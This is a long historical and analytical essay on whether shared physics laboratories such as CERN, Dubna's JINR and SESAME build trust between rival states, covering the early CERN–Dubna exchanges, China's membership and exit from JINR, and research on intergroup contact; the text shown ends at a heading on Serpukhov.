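# Do shared physics laboratories build trust between rivals? The record of CERN, Dubna and SESAME

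## What the trust claim says and how it can be tested

Since the 1950s, groups of states have jointly paid for physics laboratories that none of them wanted to pay for alone. The best known is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, was its counterpart in the socialist world. SESAME is a newer laboratory in Jordan whose members include Israel, Iran and the Palestinian Authority. People who have run these laboratories often say that they also build trust between countries that distrust or even fight one another.

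Herwig Schopper, a German physicist who directed CERN from 1981 to 1988 and later helped to start SESAME, has made the claim that shared laboratories build trust more fully than anyone. In *CERN and SESAME*, a talk at CERN, he said the laboratory was founded both to promote science and to "create trust between people of different countries, traditions and mentalities". He told Science Business for *Switzerland and the UK play an important role in scientific projects* that when scientists work on a common project, "that transfers to the politicians and you can build up confidence". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helped to set up both CERN and SESAME, and its officials have spoken in similar terms. Irina Bokova, then its director-general, said at SESAME's opening ceremony in 2017 that the laboratory embodied UNESCO's mission of peace through collaboration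 "at its very best", according to CERN's *SESAME facility*. CERN's current director-general used similar language in *Particle Physics*, a lecture in Tokyo that presented the laboratory's 25 member states under the heading "Science for peace" (Thomson, 2026).

The claim now also comes up in debates on artificial intelligence. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, has asked whether a laboratory on CERN's model might let states tackle the governance of AI "in an environment of depoliticized cooperation", but has noted the difficulty that most leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* describes "CERN for AI" as a label for several conflicting plans. Only some of them would bring rivals together in one laboratory, and the record of the physics laboratories is the natural precedent for those.

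### Why states share an accelerator

An accelerator is a machine that drives charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to high energy. Electric fields push the particles forward and magnets steer them. In a ring, the particles pass through the same electric fields on every lap and gain energy each time. Physicists then direct the beam at a target or a second beam and study the debris. The higher the energy, the heavier the particles a collision can create and the finer the structure it can reveal. But particles are harder to steer at higher energy, so reaching it requires stronger magnets or a larger ring, both of which cost more. Electrons on a curved path also give off intense light, from infrared to X-rays. A synchrotron light source is a ring built to produce this light, which visiting researchers use to examine proteins, new materials or ancient manuscripts.

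No European country in the early 1950s was willing to finance the world's largest accelerator by itself. Another reason to share one was that it had little or no direct military use. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, describes how politicians of the time were excited about nuclear energy, but CERN's planners deliberately chose an accelerator instead because nuclear energy's military and industrial uses made it too sensitive for a joint laboratory. States could therefore join to share the cost, whether or not they trusted each other, and they risked few secrets by joining. This makes a shared laboratory weak evidence of trust between rivals.

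Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, including communist Yugoslavia and countries that had recently fought each other in the Second World War. Eleven socialist states founded JINR in 1956. The Institute for High Energy Physics (IHEP) at Protvino, which physicists usually call Serpukhov after the nearby town, was a Soviet national laboratory. Its accelerator set the world energy record in 1967, and Western physicists worked there as guests under negotiated agreements. SESAME is a synchrotron light source near Amman. Its members when it opened were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey.

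### Science diplomacy and trust

The field is usually called science diplomacy, a term that spread after a joint report by Britain's Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010). The two bodies used the term for three activities: informing foreign policy with scientific advice ("science in diplomacy"), helping scientists to cooperate across borders ("diplomacy for science"), and using scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries ("science for diplomacy"). They held that scientific values are the same everywhere and can help to "build trust between nations", and they named CERN as perhaps the best example of an institution that serves the third purpose.

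Fifteen years later, in the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), they reduced the scheme to two headings, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science", partly because readers kept confusing the original three. They also widened it, so that sanctions and restrictions on visiting researchers now count as diplomacy acting on science, as a joint laboratory does. Historians put more stress on the state. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto's *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (2025) defines science diplomacy as governments' use of scientific collaboration or advice to advance national interests abroad or to support international initiatives. To cover all these uses, science diplomacy can be defined as the use of scientific cooperation or advice to serve relations between states, or the use of diplomacy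 to make science possible. This definition does not imply that relations improve.

Trust here means accepting a risk from what someone may do, in the expectation that they will not exploit it, rather than friendly dealing in general. A physicist who sends unpublished data to a rival group trusts that group. A government that signs an arms agreement it cannot fully verify trusts the other signatory on the parts it cannot check. Two states that share time on a machine under a detailed contract may need very little trust, because they can rely on the contract. Dependence can also steady a relationship without trust, since a state that needs a shared machine has a reason to avoid a quarrel even if it suspects its partners. *Big science ambassadors and diplomacy in the fight for peace* (2024), an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, describes the hope behind science diplomacy as resting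 on "partnerships and dependencies".

### Four levels of effect

Claims about laboratories and trust move easily from physicists to nations. It helps to separate four levels at which a laboratory might have an effect:

1. Contact: scientists from rival states meet and work together.
2. Trust between scientists: they come to rely on one another in ways that carry some risk.
3. Trust or communication between governments: officials believe each other more, or talk through a channel that they would otherwise lack.
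4. An effect on the conflict: a war, an arms race or a dispute takes a different course.

An invented case shows why evidence of an effect at one level is not evidence of an effect at the next. Two neighbours, Arland and Belland, dispute a province. Both join a laboratory, and thirty physicists from each side spend three years building a detector together. By the end they exchange half-finished drafts and doubtful results, which a competitor could steal or mock. The laboratory has produced contact and trust between scientists, and the physicists could truthfully tell a journalist that it built trust. But Belland's security service hears about the drafts, concludes that its physicists are leaking information, and begins to vet their travel, so the friendships have made one government more suspicious. When soldiers later exchange fire on the border and war follows, neither cabinet considers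 the laboratory.

Conversely, Belland's foreign ministry might pass a message to Arland at a meeting of the laboratory's council even if none of the physicists had become friends. CERN's council has two delegates from each member state, one for the government and one for national scientific interests, so officials do meet there.

A claim about governments therefore has to identify a person or procedure that takes trust or information from the laboratory to those who decide. Informal talks on arms control included such a procedure. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet academies of science held meetings on the understanding that both sides would report back to their political leaders, as the Royal Society noted in 2010. Physicists at an accelerator don't have the task of reporting back.

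Schopper (2022), in *Science for peace?*, recalls that American and Soviet disarmament negotiators in Geneva had reached an impasse in 1985, and one of them asked him to invite the key experts to CERN. Over a confidential dinner, "the knot was untied". He takes this as proof that trust from scientific cooperation can influence politics. If the story is accurate, it is a case of communication between governments, at the third level. But in his account, CERN provided neutral ground and a discreet host, which another private venue might also have done. Trust among physicists may have made the negotiators think of CERN, but the anecdote does not establish that.

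### Three traps in the evidence

If relations between two states improved after their scientists began to share a laboratory, the improvement may already have been under way and made the laboratory possible. Governments often sign scientific agreements because relations are getting better, and the Royal Society and AAAS acknowledged in 2010 that such agreements have long served to "symbolise improving political relations". Their examples fit this pattern. The first bilateral treaty between the United States and Libya, in 2004, was a scientific agreement, and it came after Libya had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The first agreement between the United States and the People's Republic of China followed American recognition in 1979. This reverse causation would produce a correlation between shared science and peace even if shared science had no effect on peace.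 Dates give some protection against the error, because cooperation that began or grew while relations were getting worse is more informative than cooperation that began in a thaw.

Selection is another source of bias. Physicists who apply to work beside colleagues from an enemy state are probably more open to them than the average citizen, or even the average physicist, so their warm memories may reflect attitudes they already held. During the Cold War, states also chose who could go abroad. CERN's planners had picked a field with few secrets, so success there is a poor guide to fields that governments regard as vital to their security.

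Finally, there is usually no comparison case. France and West Germany were both founding members of CERN and did reconcile, but in the same years they also joined the Council of Europe and the European Coal and Steel Community, traded heavily and faced a common Soviet threat. Nobody can observe a postwar Europe that had all of these but no CERN. There are also too few shared laboratories for statistics to help much. The partial substitutes are pairs of rivals that had no common laboratory, periods before an exchange began or after it ended, and documents in which an official gives a scientific contact as the reason for a decision. Such documents would be the most convincing evidence, because they would show how contact between scientists influenced an official decision.

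### What experiments on contact have found

The step from contact to trust between individuals is the one researchers can test directly, and psychologists have studied a closely related question for some seventy years. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when four conditions hold: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share goals, they cooperate, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. An international laboratory meets the last three about as well as any institution can. Equal status is less certain where one side owns the machine or pays most of the costs.

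*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. It measured the link between contact and prejudice as a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no relation and negative values meaning that more contact goes with less prejudice. The average was −0.20 for surveys and field studies and −0.34 for true experiments, in which researchers assigned people to contact at random, but experiments supplied only 36 of the 696 samples in the main analysis. Selection did not seem to explain the result, because the link was stronger where participants had no choice about the contact (−0.28) than where they had full choice (−0.22). Allport's conditions helped but were not essential, since programmes designed around them averaged −0.29 and the rest averaged −0.20.

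One check gave the theory less support. Journals tend to print positive results, and a statistical model that adjusts for unpublished studies reduced the overall correlation to almost zero. A modest effect, about −0.11, remained in the 118 samples that compared separate groups with strong controls.

A later, stricter review by Paluck, Green and Green, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, included only studies that assigned contact at random and measured results at least a day after the contact began. Of hundreds of studies, 27 qualified. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.55. Twenty-four of the 27 estimates showed a reduction. But larger and more precise studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with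 disappointing results went unpublished. Effects were largest for prejudice against people with disabilities. No study examined contact between racial groups among people over 25, the age group of most working physicists. Paluck, Green and Green concluded that "the jury is still out" on contact as a policy tool.

Only a few of these experiments involved groups with a history of violence. In northern Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren offered poor Christian and Muslim men sixteen weeks of computer training, randomly assigning them to mixed or single-religion classes. Prejudice did not change. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but Paluck and colleagues report that this was because the single-religion classes made men discriminate more than those who took no class.

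Salma Mousa's football experiment in Iraq, published in *Science* in 2020, comes closest to testing whether goodwill spreads. Mousa assigned Christian players displaced by the Islamic State either to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim members. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to train with Muslims six months later. Outside the league, however, they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not change consistently.

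These findings make it plausible that shared laboratories build trust between scientists, though the best evidence is thin and comes mostly from students. They offer much less support for trust at higher levels, such as between governments. Most of the experiments measured how individuals felt or behaved, and none measured the conduct of a government. The political scientist H. D. Forbes has argued that contact can cure individual prejudice but not group conflict. Pettigrew and Tropp answer that many psychologists would dispute the distinction, since a change of attitude toward a whole outgroup necessarily involves the group level. Their own data do show attitudes changing in this way, though the Iraqi results are hard to reconcile with this. Even if they are right, a few thousand physicists are a tiny part of any nation, and a population's feelings are only one influence on its country's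 foreign policy.

### The dispute over science diplomacy

Historians and sociologists have been the harshest critics of the trust claim. In 2025 the Royal Society and AAAS listed the charges that its advocates were naive, that they had created a buzzword, that they were imposing an idea of the rich North on the South, and that their rhetoric hid less admirable national interests. The last charge has solid support in the archives. Hof and colleagues describe Cold War exchange as a resource for physicists that governments also used to display superiority, preserve their advantages and sometimes spy. In their account, rivalry was one motive for cooperation, because a laboratory that attracted the best partners gained on its competitors.

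Other critics question the picture of science as neutral ground. Strasser's *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* traces how the Swiss government worked to "depoliticize" and "demilitarize" CERN and similar bodies. Officials had to create this neutrality, which implies that they could also undo it. Charlotte Rungius, who studied SESAME for the research project S4D4C, concludes that the laboratory will do most for diplomacy if it does not try to be a diplomatic project. Talk of building bridges has led some people to suspect a political agenda that competes with the laboratory's scientific aims.

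Defenders of the trust claim have conceded some points. In their 2025 report, the Royal Society and AAAS acknowledged that critics had found the earlier one too optimistic, called science diplomacy a tool that can serve rivalry as well as cooperation, and wrote that events had disproved any assumption that international facilities could "somehow rise above geopolitics". But they still kept trust as a central theme. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* that the new framework still oversimplifies power and politics, and that science diplomacy is better understood as a way to navigate complexity than to forge harmony.

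Writing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Schopper granted that science generally cannot help in an acute conflict, but argued that it is valuable on the "day after", when former enemies must talk again and some of them already know each other. This claim is more modest than the one about politicians and harder to refute, because it predicts only that, once the fighting ends, old scientific ties will help to restart relations sooner than they otherwise would. Schopper supports it with examples from his own life. As a young German he spent a sabbatical in Sweden in 1948 with the physicist Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis, and in 1957 he attended a conference in Israel, where his hosts received him without resentment. But the Swedish visit took place six years before CERN existed, so far-sighted individuals had restored that tie without a shared laboratory. The claim still needs evidence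 that a laboratory adds to what such people can do on their own.

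## Dubna: exchanges with CERN and the break with China, 1955 to 1966

JINR is an awkward first case for the claim that shared laboratories build trust, because the Soviet government founded it partly out of distrust of CERN. Its site at Dubna began as a secret branch of the Soviet atomic project. According to a history from JINR's archive, the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked in January 1946 for a cyclotron (an early type of circular accelerator) more powerful than the American one. He hoped it would lead to new elements and to a cheaper source of atomic energy than uranium. Prisoners from a labour camp helped build the laboratory in a swampy forest beside the Volga, and the authorities named it the Hydrotechnical Laboratory to disguise its purpose. The first accelerator started in December 1949. A much larger one was under construction in August 1955, when Soviet nuclear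 physicists appeared abroad in large numbers for the first time since the war, at the United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

### Why the socialist states built their own institute

During the conference the Soviet delegation informally proposed joining CERN, and CERN scientists turned the idea down. Khandozhko's *Quantum Tunneling through the Iron Curtain* (2019), a study of Dubna as a Cold War crossing point, takes this account from the memoir of a senior Soviet atomic official. CERN had an ordinary reason to refuse because, as Hof and colleagues point out, it had suspended the admission of new members for at least two years. The official argument was that the new organisation should establish itself first, and CERN's council had discussed this in February 1955, six months before the conference. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia, both CERN members,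 had invited Poland to consider joining. These mixed signals fed a suspicion in Moscow that the West wanted to divide the Eastern bloc.

On 4 November 1955 Boris Vannikov, deputy head of the ministry in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a top-secret note on whether to join CERN. He believed that the American government had orchestrated CERN and, although the United States was not a member, would "make extensive use of the results". He also argued that paying for CERN's buildings and machines would not guarantee the socialist countries access to them in the event of "possible complications", a phrase that Hof and colleagues take as a doubt about Swiss neutrality. The ministry advised against joining and proposed an eastern laboratory instead, which could then agree with CERN to share data and host each other's staff.

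Vannikov's plan suited a government that expected its partners to let it down. A member of CERN depends on the host country and the other members, and may lose its investment in a crisis, whereas a country with a comparable machine of its own can exchange access and stop at any time. Vannikov wanted contact with the West that required very little trust. His picture of CERN was exaggerated, though it had some basis. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had promoted the idea of a European laboratory at UNESCO in 1950, and had also endorsed a report that treated science as a means of containing communism in Europe. The risk of exclusion was also real. CERN broke with Russia in 2024, though only after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

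Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2024) give a less suspicious account in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. In their account, Soviet physicists who had lived under strict secrecy enjoyed their first international recognition in Geneva, heard there about CERN and proposed a socialist counterpart to their government. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because physicists who wanted foreign colleagues needed the consent of officials, and fear of American influence was an argument that officials would accept.

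In January 1956 the Central Committee resolved to invite twelve countries to a founding meeting. In letters to their communist parties, it repeated the warning about American influence on CERN, but tactfully left this out of the letter to Yugoslavia. It also assured all twelve that an institute of their own would not isolate them, because the institute's powerful accelerator would give them a secure basis for working with the capitalist West. India and Yugoslavia sent nobody. Delegates from the other ten met their Soviet hosts in Moscow, voted to keep the word "Eastern" out of the institute's name, and signed the agreement on 26 March 1956.

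The Soviet Union handed over the two laboratories already at Dubna and paid 47 per cent of the budget. China paid 20 per cent, and the smaller countries paid between 1 and 7 per cent each. The first director, Dmitry Blokhintsev, was a Soviet physicist and Party member who had directed the construction of the world's first nuclear power station, at Obninsk. His deputies were a Pole and a Czech. By the end of 1957, 104 foreign specialists had arrived, some with their families, according to *JINR issues results* (2025), an article in the institute's newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*.

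The Party still closely supervised the institute where these specialists worked, and state policy governed both their contact with foreigners and its limits. In 1958 Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had led the construction of Dubna's first accelerator, got into difficulties involving a foreigner. Blokhintsev did not have the power to decide his future, so the decision went to a secretary of the Central Committee. According to *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, the reply was that a man who "cannot cope with a foreigner" had no business at an international institute. A Party meeting at his laboratory followed that summer.

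Dubna's first Western guests came from France, but their visits are weak evidence that shared work builds trust, because Moscow had trusted Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie politically for years before the visits began. Both were Nobel laureates. Frédéric, a communist, had offered to share atomic information with the Soviet Union in 1945. The French government dismissed him as head of its atomic programme in 1950, after he declared that communist scientists would never help to make war on the Soviet Union. He was among the first foreigners to work at Dubna, while it was still under military control. In February 1956 Irène asked permission to send one of her staff to the Dubna accelerator, and every level of the Soviet bureaucracy agreed. The French visitor worked there for a year on the Soviet payroll.

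### The first exchange with CERN

Vannikov's idea of trading visits took more than four years to bring an exchange visitor to CERN. Lock (1975), in *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975*, dates the first approach to late 1957, when Marian Danysz, JINR's Polish vice-director, visited CERN. Danysz suggested to Cornelis Bakker, CERN's director-general, that the laboratories exchange physicists and accelerator experts for short stays. Lock, a British physicist, later ran CERN's exchange programmes, so he knew the details but also had a stake in the story.

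Little happened for over a year, because CERN was concentrating on its new accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron. Dubna then had the stronger machine. Its synchrophasotron, which began work in 1957, fired protons at a stationary target with an energy of 10 GeV (ten billion electronvolts). The Proton Synchrotron would reach 28 GeV. *From Geneva, with love (to science)* (2024), another article in the Dubna newspaper, tells how the Soviet physicist S. Ya. Nikitin visited CERN while it was finishing the Proton Synchrotron and gave John Adams, who led its construction, a bottle of vodka to drink when it beat Dubna's record. The two sides were clearly on good terms as competitors before any formal exchange existed.

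According to documents in CERN's archive, Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR raised the question of visits again on 4 February 1959. Bakker answered on 5 March that he was strongly in favour in principle. In September he chaired an informal meeting on international cooperation over accelerators, and then consulted the member states. On 1 December he told CERN's council that all the delegations supported exchanges "provided they were reciprocal", and the council approved them the next day. In June 1960 Adams, by then acting director-general, was authorised to make the arrangements. He told Blokhintsev that the Swiss government would grant the visas.

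Three physicists from Dubna arrived at CERN on 18 July 1960 for six months. Two were theorists, Vladimir Meshcheryakov (not the Mikhail of the 1958 affair) and Rostislav Ryndin. According to CERN's archive, they continued projects they had begun at home. The third, the experimentalist Yuri Sherbakov, helped to run CERN's smaller accelerator, a 600 MeV (million electronvolt) synchrocyclotron.

These visits didn't require much trust. A theorist needs a desk, a library and colleagues to discuss ideas with. CERN's synchrocyclotron was slightly weaker than the one Dubna already had, so Sherbakov was unlikely to learn anything from it that CERN would have wanted to protect. The visits showed that the paperwork could be done, which mattered to those who wanted more visits.

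The return visit began early in 1961. Lock remembered two physicists and an accelerator expert going to Dubna, but Hof and colleagues, working from CERN's archive, count two researchers, who stayed six months. The first exchange therefore involved five or six people in total. Adams and Blokhintsev agreed to continue it, and Sam Dakin, CERN's director of administration, invited staff to apply. Applicants were interested in, among other things, designing accelerators and bubble chambers, which are vessels of liquid where charged particles leave trails of bubbles that a camera records. A year later CERN's visitors took their families and needed some basic Russian. They worked on theory, detectors, data handling and nuclear physics, and at the Dubna synchrocyclotron.

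In 1963 CERN opened the visits to scientists from institutes in its member states through a travelling fellowship scheme. Dubna hosted the main international conference on high-energy physics in 1964, and from 1965 it regularly invited CERN scientists to specialised seminars. By 1966 both sides considered the exchange useful and were planning to extend it to the larger Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov. The programme remained small and was based on letters between the two laboratories rather than a treaty.

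### Did Berlin and Cuba interrupt it?

The timing of the CERN–JINR exchange is mixed evidence for the claim that shared laboratories build trust. The 1959 negotiations took place during a thaw, a year after the United States and the Soviet Union had signed their own agreement on cultural and scientific exchange. But on 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later. CERN still authorised the arrangements in June, and the Dubna physicists arrived in July.

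The exchange also seems to have continued through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the year Adams and Blokhintsev agreed to continue the exchange. The missile crisis came in October 1962, while CERN was sending more people to Dubna and for a wider range of work. Neither Lock nor Hof and colleagues mention a pause. Their chronologies go by year, so they could easily have missed a month's visa delay in autumn 1962, but probably not a long suspension.

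Exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union fared worse. Hof and colleagues report that the U-2 affair and the Cuban crisis held back the programme. So did each side's insistence on a balanced flow of information and on receiving a specialist of equal value for every one it sent. CERN's council had also asked for reciprocity but applied the condition more loosely. The first documented long stay by American high-energy physicists in the Soviet Union came only in 1970.

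This comparison limits what the exchange between CERN and Dubna can prove about rivals. CERN was a laboratory of mostly Western European states on neutral Swiss soil. The United States was not a member, and CERN had no part in the quarrel over Cuba. The two states with the most serious conflict had the weakest exchange. The exchange that survived was between institutions with little reason to stop it, which may explain its survival better than trust does.

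*The Ties That Bind* (2000), CERN's text for a joint exhibition, states that political confrontation did not affect the "extensive contacts" between the two laboratories. Confrontation does not appear to have stopped the visits in the early 1960s, but with only half a dozen visitors, the contacts were not extensive. Larger numbers came only with the Serpukhov agreement of 1967. Politics had also affected the contacts from the start, since fear of American influence was one reason Soviet physicists were visitors at CERN rather than members.

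### How far trust spread

The visits clearly produced contact, and there is some evidence, though less, that they produced trust between scientists. On his first trip to the Soviet Union, for a seminar at Dubna in June 1965, Lock went on to Alma Ata and Tashkent in Central Asia, where he found Soviet institutes analysing photographic emulsions and bubble-chamber film from CERN. Sharing raw data takes some trust, because others could find a laboratory's mistakes, and perhaps its discoveries, before it does. The risk was modest, however, because accelerators produced far more film than any one laboratory could analyse, and CERN benefited from the help.

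Bogolubov, who had succeeded Blokhintsev as JINR's director, took a bolder step when he visited CERN in 1966 and proposed a small closed seminar on the future of the field. Thirty-five people attended it in Riga the following June, and laboratory directors from both blocs outlined their plans for new machines. They had some reason to keep these plans to themselves, since they were competing for the next energy record. But they probably revealed little that would have stayed secret for long, because governments pay for accelerators only after long public argument.

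Lock wrote in 1975 that "many personal friendships" had come out of the collaborations with Dubna and the Soviet Union, and that some participants valued them as highly as the physics. There is no reason to doubt him, but he was looking back over two decades that included the Serpukhov project, which had brought far more people together, and the participants had chosen to join. His remark is consistent with the experiments on contact, but it does not show whether anyone's view of the other country changed.

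Despite good personal relations, some Western physicists remained wary of the Soviet government's control over science. In March 1960, while CERN and JINR were preparing the first visits, members of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics were discussing when a Soviet physicist might become its president. Nevill Mott, a British past president, did not want to give the post to someone from a country whose government "still exercises so close a control over scientific activities". Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found that Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian who was then president, and the heads of other European committees felt the same. The head of the American committee was more willing to have a Soviet president soon. The union chose Blokhintsev as a vice-president in 1960 and elected him president in 1966, in line with an unwritten agreement made in 1960.

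The Europeans were worried about the government behind the Soviet scientists, and working together could do little about that. Even an honest Soviet physicist might need permission to promise a visit, a preprint or a vote. Through contact, physicists learned which colleagues they could rely on, but also how little those colleagues could decide. Vladimir Veksler, who designed Dubna's large accelerator, joked that physicists now had to add "diplomatic physics" to the experimental and theoretical kinds.

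Governments took part in the exchange mainly by giving permission. The CERN member states approved the scheme, the Swiss granted visas, and the Soviet authorities decided who could travel. The clearest evidence of what Soviet officials hoped to gain comes from a related decision in 1956, when the Party approved membership of the international physics union. Vladimir Kirillin, head of the Central Committee's science department, wrote that ties with foreigners would create "opportunities for obtaining broad information about achievements of foreign science". A government can want information from people it does not trust, and may want it more because it does not trust them.

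The closest thing to trust between authorities developed among the officials who handled visas and travel. Lock reported that by 1975 repeated dealings between the staff of CERN, JINR and the Soviet atomic energy committee had made these arrangements routine, and the officials had learned what to expect of one another. This was a real but modest gain at the third level, and most of it came after 1966. There is no sign that any message about Berlin or Cuba passed through Dubna. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban crisis by letter and through private talks between the president's brother and the Soviet ambassador.

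### China as partner and rival

CERN and JINR managed a small exchange although they belonged to opposing blocs. China's membership of JINR tests whether working together can keep two allied governments on good terms. The conditions were favourable, since in 1956 China and the Soviet Union shared an ideology and a laboratory, with scientists on long stays there. Even so, the two countries were rivals within a decade.

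The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that China's new government cut most ties with Western science after the 1949 revolution, so its nuclear physicists could study and work with almost nobody outside the Eastern bloc. Dubna gave them a leading accelerator and an international staff, which they could not find at home. In return, China paid a fifth of the budget, more than any member except the host. Its scientists did not quite have the equal status that Gordon Allport thought favourable to good contact, because the machines had been Soviet until 1956, the institute stood on Soviet territory and the director was a Soviet citizen.

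Wang Ganchang was the most senior Chinese physicist at Dubna. He earned his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner in 1933 and in 1941 proposed a way to detect the neutrino, a particle that barely interacts with matter. He came to the Soviet Union in April 1956, when, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders*, China began sending specialists to the institute so that it could develop high-energy physics at home. He headed the bubble chamber group and became a vice-director of the institute in 1959.

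In 1960 a team led by Veksler and Wang discovered the antisigma-minus hyperon, the antiparticle of a short-lived, heavier relative of the proton. When JINR created its own prizes in 1961, the team received the first, according to the CERN Courier. Soviet and Chinese physicists had made the institute's best-known early discovery together while relations between their governments were deteriorating, and by 1961 the alliance was in serious trouble.

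The quarrel was about ideology, leadership of the communist world and the risk of war with the United States, and nuclear weapons were part of it. JINR had been part of a larger programme of Soviet nuclear aid. A Wilson Center summary of Soviet policy lists an "Eastern Atomic Energy Institute" for training specialists, evidently JINR under an early name. The programme also included a research reactor and a cyclotron in China and joint uranium mining. The aid was formally peaceful, but Mao Zedong intended from the start to build a weapons programme on it. In 1957 the Soviet Union began to help with weapons directly.

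*Between aid and restriction* (2012), an article in *Asian Perspective*, attributes both the Soviet Union's nuclear aid to China and the end of that aid to politics in Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the aid in 1954 because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle at home. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 alarmed the Soviet leadership, because China risked war with the United States by shelling islands held by its Nationalist rivals. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the Soviet Union had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons programme.

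China remained a member of Dubna for almost five more years, which is perhaps the best point in the institute's favour. Leaving would have meant ending a treaty with ten other signatories, which was harder than ending a bilateral promise, and losing access to the accelerators at once. But membership only kept the two countries in contact and did not protect the quality of that contact. Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021), in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, conclude that political tension hampered the work of the Chinese scientists after the split, and the physicist Wang Ganchang's stay ended in 1960.

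Member governments met on 7 and 8 June 1965 to discuss the institute's research plans for 1966 to 1970 and changes to its organisation. China's representative voted against a series of resolutions and then announced that his country would withdraw on 1 July. The institute formally notified the Chinese ambassador in Moscow of the withdrawal. *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965), a Chinese foreign ministry document in the Wilson Center's digital archive, gives no reason for the decision. It records only that the representatives at the institute wished for closer cooperation among the members.

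Cooperation at Dubna did not visibly slow the Sino-Soviet split, which damaged the laboratory's work. China's reliance on Soviet teachers, machines and designs did not steady the relationship either. When the Soviet Union withdrew its weapons aid, the Chinese leadership resolved to rely on no other country. China tested its first atomic bomb nine months before it left JINR.

### What the Dubna physicists took home

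Some of the physicists trained at Dubna helped to build that bomb. Wang Ganchang joined the weapons programme in 1961 and became one of its scientific leaders. Zhou Guangzhao, a young theorist who had worked at Dubna since 1957, returned to China the same year and joined the programme's theoretical department. Liu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern. They write that experience at Dubna turned Chinese scientists into "a new force in China's nuclear industry" who strengthened the country's nuclear weapons as well as its particle theory and accelerator technology.

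It is less clear how much of their usefulness came from Dubna. Research there concerned the behaviour of particles at high energy, which is of no direct help in designing a bomb. A weapons designer has to know how to compress uranium or plutonium with explosives and how neutrons multiply in the fraction of a second before the material flies apart. The Chinese scientists could take home more general skills: using detectors and large machines, working in big teams, and doing difficult calculations. Liu and colleagues credit Chinese theorists at Dubna with an important result on the weak nuclear force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay. People who can do that can learn to calculate an explosion, as many American and Soviet theorists already had.

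Wang Ganchang's career is a reason not to overstate the institute's influence. He had trained under one of the founders of nuclear physics more than twenty years before he went to Dubna. He had also already served the Chinese military. In April 1952 the Academy of Sciences summoned him for a secret mission to the Korean front, where Chinese commanders suspected that the Americans had used "atomic shells" (Wang, 2010, *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*). His government would very probably have called on him to work on the bomb even without Dubna. Younger colleagues, who had no Berlin doctorate and no other route to a modern laboratory, probably owed Dubna more.

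Historians also disagree about how much Soviet help mattered overall. *Between aid and restriction* holds that it laid the foundation of China's nuclear industry. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argues that the split put the weapons programme on a successful course, and that success would have been unlikely if China had kept relying on Soviet help. Both may be true of different years. China needed the reactors, mines and trained people of the 1950s before self-reliance could achieve anything, and the withdrawal of aid then forced it to use them. China tested a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years later.

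Even a modest contribution from Dubna to China's weapons programme is a problem for the claim that shared laboratories build trust. The Chinese physicists who moved most successfully between the two countries, and whom Soviet colleagues had honoured with a joint prize, brought home skills that their government used to arm itself, eventually against the Soviet Union among others. Nothing suggests that the physicists acted in bad faith, but even if all of them had trusted their Soviet colleagues completely, their skills would have served whatever policy Beijing adopted. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and by then both countries had hydrogen bombs.

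The Chinese case also suggests that accelerator physics was not entirely safe to share. A laboratory may be able to publish all its results without harm, but it also trains people, and no agreement can control what they do after they leave. A state that fears its partner may become an enemy therefore has a reason to restrict even open science, which is roughly what the strict American reciprocity rules tried to do.

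Herwig Schopper's more modest claim is that old scientific ties help former enemies on the "day after". Chinese researchers eventually returned to Dubna. At a symposium that JINR reported, the nuclear physicist Zhao Hongwei recalled working in one of its laboratories from 1992 to 1995, and others described their own time there. But the scientists came back 27 years after China had walked out, and after China and the Soviet Union had restored normal relations in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing.

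## CERN at Serpukhov: equipment for access to the largest accelerator, 1964 to 1975

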